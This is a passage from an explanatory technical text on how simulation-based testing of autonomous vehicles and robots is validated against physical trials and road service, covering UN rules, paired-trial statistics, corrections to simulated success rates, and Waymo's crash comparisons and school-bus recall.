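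Accounts of the timing differ because the vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the forum had adopted the rules in June, while The Straits Times reported that they take effect in January 2027. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, countries have six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is legally considered adopted and enters into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. It will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

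The global technical regulation has no such common date for manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum and explain why.

The global text requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to an independent website's summary of the proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026). UNECE is the UN commission that hosts the forum. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, monitor vehicles in service and present a *safety case*, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft required evidence that all three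 kinds of testing are credible. Physical tests need this evidence too, because a foam pedestrian on a test track may reflect radar differently from a person.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, called for manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This resembles the EU requirement and fits the principle that a simulator's credibility should be judged for a specific use.

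The UN rules put less weight on fixed numbers than traditional vehicle standards do. According to minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that both instruments rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise reports that the draft global text sets no single performance threshold.

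Regulators are still working out how to judge simulations in detail. At a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing for vehicle rules in general, most participants wanted to build on the text for automated driving. However, UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters they still had to agree on. Guidance on the two new instruments, including how to assess simulators, was also still in draft. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the drafters expected to restructure and refine it for a September 2026 meeting.

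After reviewing the manufacturer's evidence, assessors run *confirmatory tests* of their own. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory proposal from April 2026, would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. This could weaken the independent check if assessors use the manufacturer's simulator. New test cases may still reveal faults in the autopilot that the manufacturer missed, but if the simulated tyres grip too well, the confirmatory tests will contain the same error as the originals.

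## Measuring and correcting the gap between simulated and physical results

Engineers have to run the same software through the same test case both in simulation and physically to discover errors such as simulated tyres that grip too well. Comparing the two results measures the simulation-to-reality gap for that test case. With enough pairs of runs, engineers can also correct a simulated success rate, although this works much better for common outcomes than for rare ones.

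### What to compare in a paired trial

Webster and colleagues compared BERT 2's overall success rates in simulation and with volunteers, but the individual handovers differed between the two. In a paired trial, the system starts from the same position, at the same speed and with the same obstacles in simulation and in the physical test. A hard test case is then hard in both, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison.

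Engineers can compare the trajectories, verdicts or rankings from simulated and physical tests. One measure of the difference between two trajectories is the *Fréchet distance*, the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. It ignores timing, so some researchers also compare where the vehicle was at each moment. Engineers need to know how much repeated simulated runs differ, or they may mistake ordinary variation for a gap.

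The size of the difference between simulated and real trajectories may not show whether the two tests reach the same verdict. If a simulated car stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian and the real car travels 30 centimetres farther, the trajectories are almost identical but only the real car hits the pedestrian. On an empty road, a difference of several metres might not affect any verdict.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines *false confidence* as a simulated pass where the real system fails, and a *false alarm* as a simulated failure that does not happen in reality. The share of matching verdicts can hide both. If the real car fails in 1 of 100 test cases and the simulated car passes all 100, 99% of the verdicts match even though the simulator missed the only real failure.

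Many studies of the gap do not compare verdicts. A study might show, for example, that a new method makes simulated images look more like photographs, without showing that an autopilot fails in the same places in simulation and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of driving systems and found that 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 55 used a reference that included real surroundings, sensing and control, and some of that real content was recorded instead of live.

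### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports an early paired experiment that is still one of the clearest. The researchers used a 2019 version of Apollo and a detailed simulated copy of a test site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They classed a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

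About 2% of the 1,294 simulated test cases were unsafe. The researchers picked seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs in the top row were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. The other three were safe, so those simulated failures did not always transfer to the track. Simulation was still useful for choosing which cases to test, because setting up the track tests took eight people half a day and each run took another 10 to 15 minutes. If the researchers had picked test cases at random, they might have seen no unsafe runs.

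The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a simulated pass is trustworthy. Five safe runs out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Even a small error rate would matter, because 98% of cases were safe in simulation. If 5% of those were unsafe on the track, they would account for about four-fifths of all unsafe cases.

Distances varied far more than one would expect from the verdicts. In one test case, the minimum distance between the car and the pedestrian was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs, partly because a person started the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended. The researchers therefore simulated four track runs again, using the timings recorded on the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by about a metre on average, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 metres between repeated simulations.

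Fremont and colleagues also looked for the cause of each unsafe track run. In four of the six, Apollo's planner kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A test can fail in simulation and on the track for different reasons, so engineers who fix only the simulated fault may leave the physical one in place.

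### Ranking systems correctly but getting their rates wrong

Suppose three autopilots fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of simulated runs, and in 3%, 6% and 12% of physical ones. The correlation between simulated and physical rates is exactly 1, and the simulator ranks the autopilots correctly, so an engineer could use it to choose the best of the three. But a manufacturer that may release only an autopilot with a failure rate below 2% would wrongly release the first if it relied on the simulated rate, because the physical rate is 3%. Deciding whether a system is good enough therefore requires *calibration*, which means that the simulated rate matches the physical rate, and not just a correct ranking.

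A simulator can match the average physical failure rate and still rank systems wrongly. If one autopilot fails in 4% of simulated runs and 6% of physical ones, and another fails in 6% of simulated runs and 4% of physical ones, the average is 5% in both settings, but the autopilot that fails less often in simulation fails more often in physical tests.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied rankings with a small wheeled robot. They placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, scanned the room in 3D and imported the scan into a simulator called Habitat. Nine navigation programs then drove the same routes in the laboratory and the simulator, for 405 runs in each. The physical runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

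With the settings from a 2019 public competition, nearly every program succeeded almost all the time in simulation, while success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and physical success rates was only 0.18. The researchers also scored each program from 0 to 1 on whether it reached the goal and how direct its route was. By this score, 9 of the 36 pairs of programs were in the wrong order in simulation.

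Much of the problem arose because the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, as characters do in many video games. Some programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. The researchers tried turning sliding off and changing how much random error they added to the robot's movements. The best settings raised the correlation for success to 0.84 and left five pairs in the wrong order. The average error in the scores also fell from about 0.14 to 0.05. The simulator was still badly calibrated for some programs, including one that scored 0.44 in simulation and 0.58 on the robot.

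These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues, like the BERT 2 researchers, tuned their simulator and judged it on the same data. The change to sliding has a clear physical justification, so it would probably help with other programs too. The other setting they chose, no movement error at all, is harder to justify because real wheels slip. They suspect their model of movement error was unrealistic. Tuning a simulator to predict rankings can therefore make one part of it less realistic.

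### Reversed verdicts on a small car

More recently, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found cases where simulation reversed both the verdicts and the ranking. They drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles, using either an end-to-end autopilot that steered from camera images or a modular one that found obstacles with a depth sensor.

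Each autopilot was tested in four ways: with everything simulated, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual objects added to the real car's sensor data (*mixed reality*), and with everything real. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Course and autopilot | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy course, either autopilot | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
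| Hard course, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Hard course, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator missed failures of the modular autopilot and predicted failures of the end-to-end one that did not occur in physical tests. It also ranked the two in the wrong order. In the new room, it missed every failure of the end-to-end autopilot, which had learned from images of the first room and could not handle unfamiliar backgrounds.

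The researchers traced the modular autopilot's failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track, and the Fréchet distance between simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79. This steering error cannot explain the end-to-end autopilot's false alarms, because using the real car removed the error and the autopilot still failed every run until it received real images.

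With so few runs, some of these results are more certain than others. The difference between none of five and all five for the end-to-end autopilot is very unlikely to be chance. The physical ranking on the hard course is less certain, because even if the two autopilots really failed equally often, the modular one would have all four physical failures about one time in ten. Tests of a toy-sized car at walking pace or slower are also weak evidence of how large the gap is for road vehicles.

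Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as physical testing on every course, which makes it attractive for tests that would damage a real obstacle. It was bound to be closer to reality than the simulator because it used the real car, the real floor and most of the real camera image. It also runs no faster than physical testing.

There is less paired evidence for drones. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) describes one method that mixes real and simulated sensor data during a flight, and another that rebuilds a recorded flight and its surroundings in a simulator. The second method pairs a real result with a simulated one for every flight it rebuilds, but the roadmap does not report how often the verdicts agree. Most of these pairs would come from ordinary flights, since few operators have many recorded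 crashes.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

Engineers can use pairs of simulated and physical runs to correct a simulator's results without finding out what is wrong with the simulator. Statisticians introduced the method, called *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023 to combine a few reliable labels with many predictions from a machine-learning model. For example, people might label some photographs of galaxies as spiral or not, while a model labels many more. In robot testing, physical trials replace the human labels, and simulated runs the predictions.

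Let *Y* be 1 if a physical trial succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the same for its simulated counterpart. For every pair,

*Y* = *S* + (*Y* − *S*)

Averaging both sides over all the situations in which the system will operate gives

average of *Y* = average of *S* + average of (*Y* − *S*)

The left side is the physical success rate that engineers want. They can estimate the first term on the right precisely by running many simulations, and the second from a smaller number of pairs. With *N* simulated runs and *n* pairs, the estimate is

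(1/*N*) Σ *Sⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yᵢ* − *Sᵢ*)

If the simulator overstates the system's performance, the first term is too high and the second is negative by the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the simulated cases and the paired cases come from the same population.

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers then run 100 further test cases both ways, and the robot succeeds in 78 of them in simulation and 70 physically. The corrected success rate is

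80% + (70% − 78%) = 72%

Reordering the sum as 70% + (80% − 78%) shows why the result is higher than the physical rate. In simulation, the robot did slightly worse on the 100 paired cases than on the other 10,000, which suggests that the paired cases were a little harder than average. The method therefore raises the physical rate by two points.

To find the margin of error, the engineers need to know how many pairs had different verdicts. Suppose there were 12, with the robot succeeding only in simulation in 10 of them and only physically in 2. The difference *Y* − *S* is then −1 ten times, +1 twice and 0 otherwise. Its average is −0.08 and its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

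√(0.1136/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The 100 physical trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. The engineers would need about 180 physical trials to match the corrected estimate without simulation.

Adding more simulated runs hardly helps the corrected estimate. A million of them would reduce the standard error only from 3.39 points to 3.37, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

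### How many physical trials it saves

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this correction to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One control program had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled the other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 (failed to grasp the object) to 1 (completed the task).

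With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the correction reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.160. The method required more than 25% fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would need for an equally narrow interval. For a more general control program called π₀, the saving was just over 20%. These savings do not count the work of building the simulated objects and matching the cameras, lighting and table, so the method is more worthwhile for a team that will reuse its simulator.

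Simulation can reduce the number of physical tests much further when it closely follows each physical run. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) used real driving recordings and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes to estimate the average closest distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle at junctions. Using 138 real scenes paired with their simulations, plus 781 additional simulated scenes, it achieved the same precision as 807 real scenes alone would have.

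Luo and colleagues use a slightly more general correction that multiplies every simulated result by a weight. A poor simulator gets a weight near 0 and has little effect on the estimate. With the best weight, the variance is the variance from physical trials alone multiplied by

1 − *ρ*² · *N* / (*N* + *n*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the simulated and physical results in the pairs. For the delivery robot, *ρ* is about 0.71, so the variance roughly halves. The best weight is about 0.77, and it lowers the standard error only from 3.4 points to 3.3. If *ρ* were 0.3, the variance would fall by just 9%. In the driving data, it was above 0.99.

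Estimating the weight is also difficult because engineers have to use the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested this approach on artificial data whose true average they knew. In some settings with many simulated results, its confidence intervals missed the true average more often than they should have. Their own method avoided this problem because it remains valid for small samples. In practice, engineers don't know the true average, so they can't tell when an interval is too narrow.

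The same arithmetic can link any test to one that takes more time or money. In one case study, *X4Val* (2026) uses quick open-loop tests of a driving program to improve estimates from slower closed-loop simulation. This saves computing time, but it cannot correct for a gap between the closed-loop simulation and the road.

### When the correction fails

The correction can make an estimate less precise if simulated results poorly predict the results of individual physical trials. If the delivery robot's simulated and physical verdicts were unrelated, about 39 of the 100 pairs would disagree instead of 12, and the standard error would be 6.2 points, compared with 4.6 from the physical trials alone. In this example, the simple correction stops helping once 22 pairs disagree.

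Badithela and colleagues tested π₀ from three easy starting positions. Its average score was 0.98 on the real robot and 0.93 in simulation, so the simulator was reasonably well calibrated. But the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05, because the simulator could not predict which few objects would cause trouble. The differences between paired scores varied more than the physical scores did, and the correction gave no benefit.

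A learned adjustment can sometimes improve a weak correlation, but training it also takes data. For a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and physical errors in speed. They trained a model to predict the physical error from the simulated one and the commanded speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs of simulated and physical trials would then be as informative as 200 physical trials. But they had used another 50 pairs to train the model, so they saved only about five physical trials in total.

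Unrepresentative test pairs are more dangerous than a weak correlation because they bias the estimate without widening its margin of error. Suppose the delivery robot's simulated success rate is 20 points too high on crowded pavements, which make up 10% of its work, and 2 points too high elsewhere. The right correction is 3.8 points. If engineers run half their pairs on crowded pavements because those tests seem more informative, the simple average gives a correction of 11 points. They can fix this by weighting each kind of pavement by its share of the robot's work, if they know those shares. Test cases that researchers pick by hand, like the seven that Fremont and colleagues ran on the track, have no such weights.

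The additional simulated cases also have to be representative. Badithela and colleagues did not have thousands of real objects with matching models, so they took the additional objects from an existing digital library and removed the kinds that had no counterpart among the real objects. In the main π₀ experiment, the program averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the library objects. Its physical score was 0.825, and the correction would lower it to about 0.78. The lower score is right if the paired objects happened to be easy, but wrong if the library objects are harder than the real objects the robot will meet. More simulated runs with the same library would not show which is the case.

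*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the correction to delicate robot manipulation and describes a sounder procedure. Researchers draw all the test environments from one population, then randomly choose which to test physically. They rebuild the real scenes in the simulator, so the additional simulated cases do not have to come from a separate library.

Software updates can also make a correction out of date. If an update makes the delivery robot slow down near people, the 8-point correction may no longer be right, even though the simulator is the same. Engineers would then need to run some new pairs of simulated and physical tests.

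Rare failures are the hardest case. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 10,000 physical runs and once in 30,000 simulated ones. If engineers compare 100 pairs of physical and simulated runs, there is almost a 99% chance that they will see no failures. The estimated correction and its estimated standard error are then both zero, and the engineers report a failure rate that is a third of the true one. A more careful calculation would avoid the false precision, but it would show only that fewer than about 3% of pairs disagree, a bound too loose to be useful for a rate this low.

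Engineers could pair more of the dangerous cases and give them less weight, as in importance sampling. This helps only if failures become common enough to observe. In the earlier example, a driver failed to notice the ego vehicle in half of all runs, but only 1% of runs ended in failure, so 100 pairs would include about one failure. Engineers could also compare a quantity that every run produces, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. Luo and colleagues warn that their method estimates averages, which may not capture the rare events that matter most for safety. A simulator could predict the average distance at junctions very well and still be wrong about how often the distance reaches zero.

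Some test cases are too dangerous to run physically, such as a child running in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Engineers can instead use a soft dummy or add a virtual child to the real car's sensor data. With a virtual child, they can measure how the real car brakes, but they cannot tell whether it would have detected a real child, because the camera and lidar signals from the virtual child are simulated.

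## Checking test results against service on public roads

A large fleet in daily service eventually meets the rare failures that test tracks and small sets of paired trials miss. Every mile is a physical trial under conditions nobody chose. These trials can confirm or refute the operator's simulations, but only if the operator recorded the simulations' predictions beforehand, because otherwise engineers can explain away almost any result.

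### What to record before release

Suppose a new software release has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in simulation. If that rate holds on public roads, the fleet should have about 6 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, with a 96% chance of between 2 and 11. Fifteen crashes would refute the prediction. After 100 million miles, the expected count is 60 and the range is about 45 to 75, so the operator would probably notice if the true rate were a third higher.

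Before release, the operator has to fix the terms for comparing the simulation's predictions with crashes on public roads. It needs to name the software version, define an injury crash, state the margin of error and choose the crash count at which it would reject the simulation. Otherwise it could explain away a bad result by leaving out crashes that other drivers caused. It also needs separate predictions for conditions that change the risk, such as wet and dry roads. If a month is rainier than expected, engineers can then recalculate the predicted total from the actual weather instead of assuming that rain explains any difference.

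Predicting the types of crash as well as the number makes the test stricter, because a simulator with two large errors that cancel out might get the total right but would probably get the types wrong. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles and found that it had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested. If their results are accurate, a fleet running that version should crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles, and especially often in situations that require the missing skills.

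Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, does part of this. It publishes human crash rates and its comparison methods before it has enough miles to use them, and Waymo (2025) contains dated notes on every change to its data and methods. But Waymo compares its fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers, not with a rate predicted in simulation. A good result therefore supports its release process as a whole but does not show that its simulator is accurate. If the simulator had predicted 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, the actual rate of 0.67 would be more than three times the prediction but still far below the human rate.

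### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Kristofer Kusano and others at Waymo published the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
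|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports, and people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, instead of 82%, and the number avoided would be about 510, instead of the 841 estimated in Waymo (2026). Waymo does not adjust the other two human rates, which probably slightly understates its cars' advantage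 in those comparisons.

The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing Waymo's cars with a national average would be misleading. Waymo instead uses data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot match the time of day, even though people crash more often late at night, because the public mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when it stops abruptly and two other cars swerve into each other.

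Waymo's own staff wrote the peer-reviewed papers and chose the benchmarks, so outside checks matter. Outsiders can check the work because US law requires operators to report crashes, and anyone can download the reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

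IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depends on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator that files reports, but it can compare only the mix of crash types.

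Another objection to comparing autonomous vehicles with average drivers is that the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of the latest generation of cars. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but does not exclude drunk drivers.

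The data now show that Waymo's fleet has fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than average drivers on surface streets in these cities. There is too little data to draw the same conclusion about freeways, or about serious injuries in a city Waymo has recently entered. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average, but those drivers would also have had a 15% chance of having none.

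Waymo says it also has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national death rate. The count of three serious crashes may still rise, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

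### Fatal crashes with a different driver

In 2021, Waymo had driven far too few miles to learn about fatal crashes from its own record. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where its taxis operate. They could use 72 of the 107 that occurred there between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why.

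The researchers replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. A car that keeps to the speed limit might reach a junction later than the original driver did and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers generally prevented this by timing the car's approach so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle followed its path without braking or swerving. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

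In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions, made 4 less severe and did not change the other 3, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. In one of the less severe collisions, the impact speed fell from 63 to 21 km/h and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%.

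The 52 perfect results are limited evidence of the software's skill, because many of the original drivers had run a red light, pulled out in front of someone or drifted out of their lane, and software that follows the traffic rules avoids such crashes almost by definition. The 39 responses were a harder test, because the software had to react in time. Each crash had only one reconstruction, so the result might change if the other driver actually turned half a second later than the engineers estimated. All the crashes happened on dry roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) or less.

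A sample of human crashes also contains only situations in which humans crashed, so testing on it cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make. Scanlon and colleagues therefore warned against treating the results as a complete estimate of safety. They also noted that the study compared the software with the people who had crashed rather than with a good driver. *Collision avoidance effectiveness* describes a later study with a fairer baseline, which put a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver into the same situations, excluding the rear-end cases.

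Service data now provide a rough check on the simulations. Waymo's cars have had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% below the human benchmark of 404. Their 88 front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below the benchmark of 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. These results fit the simulations, where being hit from behind was the hardest crash to avoid. But an engineer could have predicted this pattern without a simulator, so a numerical prediction for each type of crash, published in 2021, would have been a much better test.

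### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo explained the fault to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

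The car had already begun to yield, so the cause does not seem to be a failure to detect the bus. Waymo did not say in the filing which tests the release had passed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scenario, the oracle or the simulator was at fault. Perhaps no test case made the car wait long enough. Perhaps the oracle checked that the car stopped and hit nobody, but not that it stayed there until the arm retracted. Or the simulated bus may have behaved so unlike a real one that the new prediction software never made a wrong prediction about it. With a suitable test case, oracle and simulator, engineers would have seen the previous release wait and the new one drive off.

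Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and an update that the company said had been successfully validated reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal school bus passings. Five of them happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that cannot explain another passing that the district reported on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

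A school bus passing in January 2026 had a different immediate cause, according to the preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. When the NTSB published the report in March 2026, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

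Engineers could not reproduce this failure by simulating the car's software alone or with an assistant who always answers correctly. They need to treat the remote staff as part of the system under test and include realistic mistakes and delays. For example, a test could give the car a wrong "No" while its cameras show flashing red lights, and check whether it remains stopped.

Neither fault appears in Waymo's crash figures, because neither caused a crash. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence about how the cars behave around school buses, because encounters with them are a tiny part of all driving. Operators therefore have to record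 traffic violations and near misses in service as well as crashes.

### Turning failures into tests

An operator can rebuild a recorded failure in its simulator and use it as a new test case. Engineers should first run the old software, which ought to fail again. If it passes, the simulation lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the corrected software would be little evidence that the fix works. Once the old software fails as it did on the road, they can vary the case. If the failure involved a stopped school bus, they might change the length of the wait, the number of lanes and whether other drivers go past.

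Near-failures can also be useful. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over when they did. Each simulation starts from the actual positions and movements of everyone involved and covers only the next few seconds, so less of it is made up than in a wholly artificial test. Waymo used these cases to develop and test software changes.

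Engineers keep such cases in a *regression suite*, a set of tests they repeat on each new version to check that it has not lost an ability. If two versions drive identically in 9,900 of 10,000 test cases, the old verdicts still apply to those cases, and engineers can concentrate on the other 100.

If the 10,000 cases are a random sample of situations from service and the new version shows no new failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that new failures affect fewer than about 3 in 10,000 situations. A fleet that meets a million situations a day could still have up to about 300 new failures a day. A suite built from past failures gives no such bound, because it is not a random sample. Developers may also tune the software to the cases they know, a risk that Scanlon and colleagues raised about their 72 crashes. Testing on cases the developers have never seen gives a fairer result.

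After these tests, the operator can install the update on part of the fleet and compare it with the old version on the same streets and days. Waymo's fleet covered about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet should have about 7 crashes in 10 million miles. If an update doubled the rate, it would have about 13. At the old rate, a count that high would happen only 2% of the time. Waymo could therefore detect a doubling within about three weeks of a full release.

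Waymo's public figures combine all its software releases, so those extra crashes would raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to about 0.70. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power. That is a good reason to combine releases for serious injuries, where 10 million miles would produce about 0.1 crashes, but a weaker one for injuries of any kind.

### When old evidence no longer applies

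Engineers cannot decide what to retest just by listing the parts of the software that changed, because a change to one part can alter what another does. In the school-bus case, a new prediction method changed what the existing feature for priority vehicles did. A change to prediction therefore requires new tests of every behaviour that uses predictions. A new camera also requires new physical measurements, because engineers validated the simulated camera against the old one.

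Cars in a new city face different roads and drivers, even if their software stays the same. In June 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. This is good evidence that the cars' ability to avoid ordinary crashes carried over to Atlanta, although one of the school-bus passings of 22 September 2025 also happened there.

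Atlanta also shows why predictions have to be specific. If Waymo's injury crash rate there were the same as in its other cities, it would have had about 6 crashes in the 8.6 million miles it had driven there by the end of June. If the percentage reduction from the local human rate were the same instead, it would have had about 10. The actual number was about 7, which is compatible with both predictions, but in a more dangerous city the two would be very different.

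Snow is a bigger change. The cities in Waymo's data get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Tests of whether the software applies right-of-way rules correctly would still be useful, but engineers would need new evidence about perception and braking. Cars need much more room to stop on snow, so engineers would also have to recalculate which test cases are critical.

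## Testing agents built on language models

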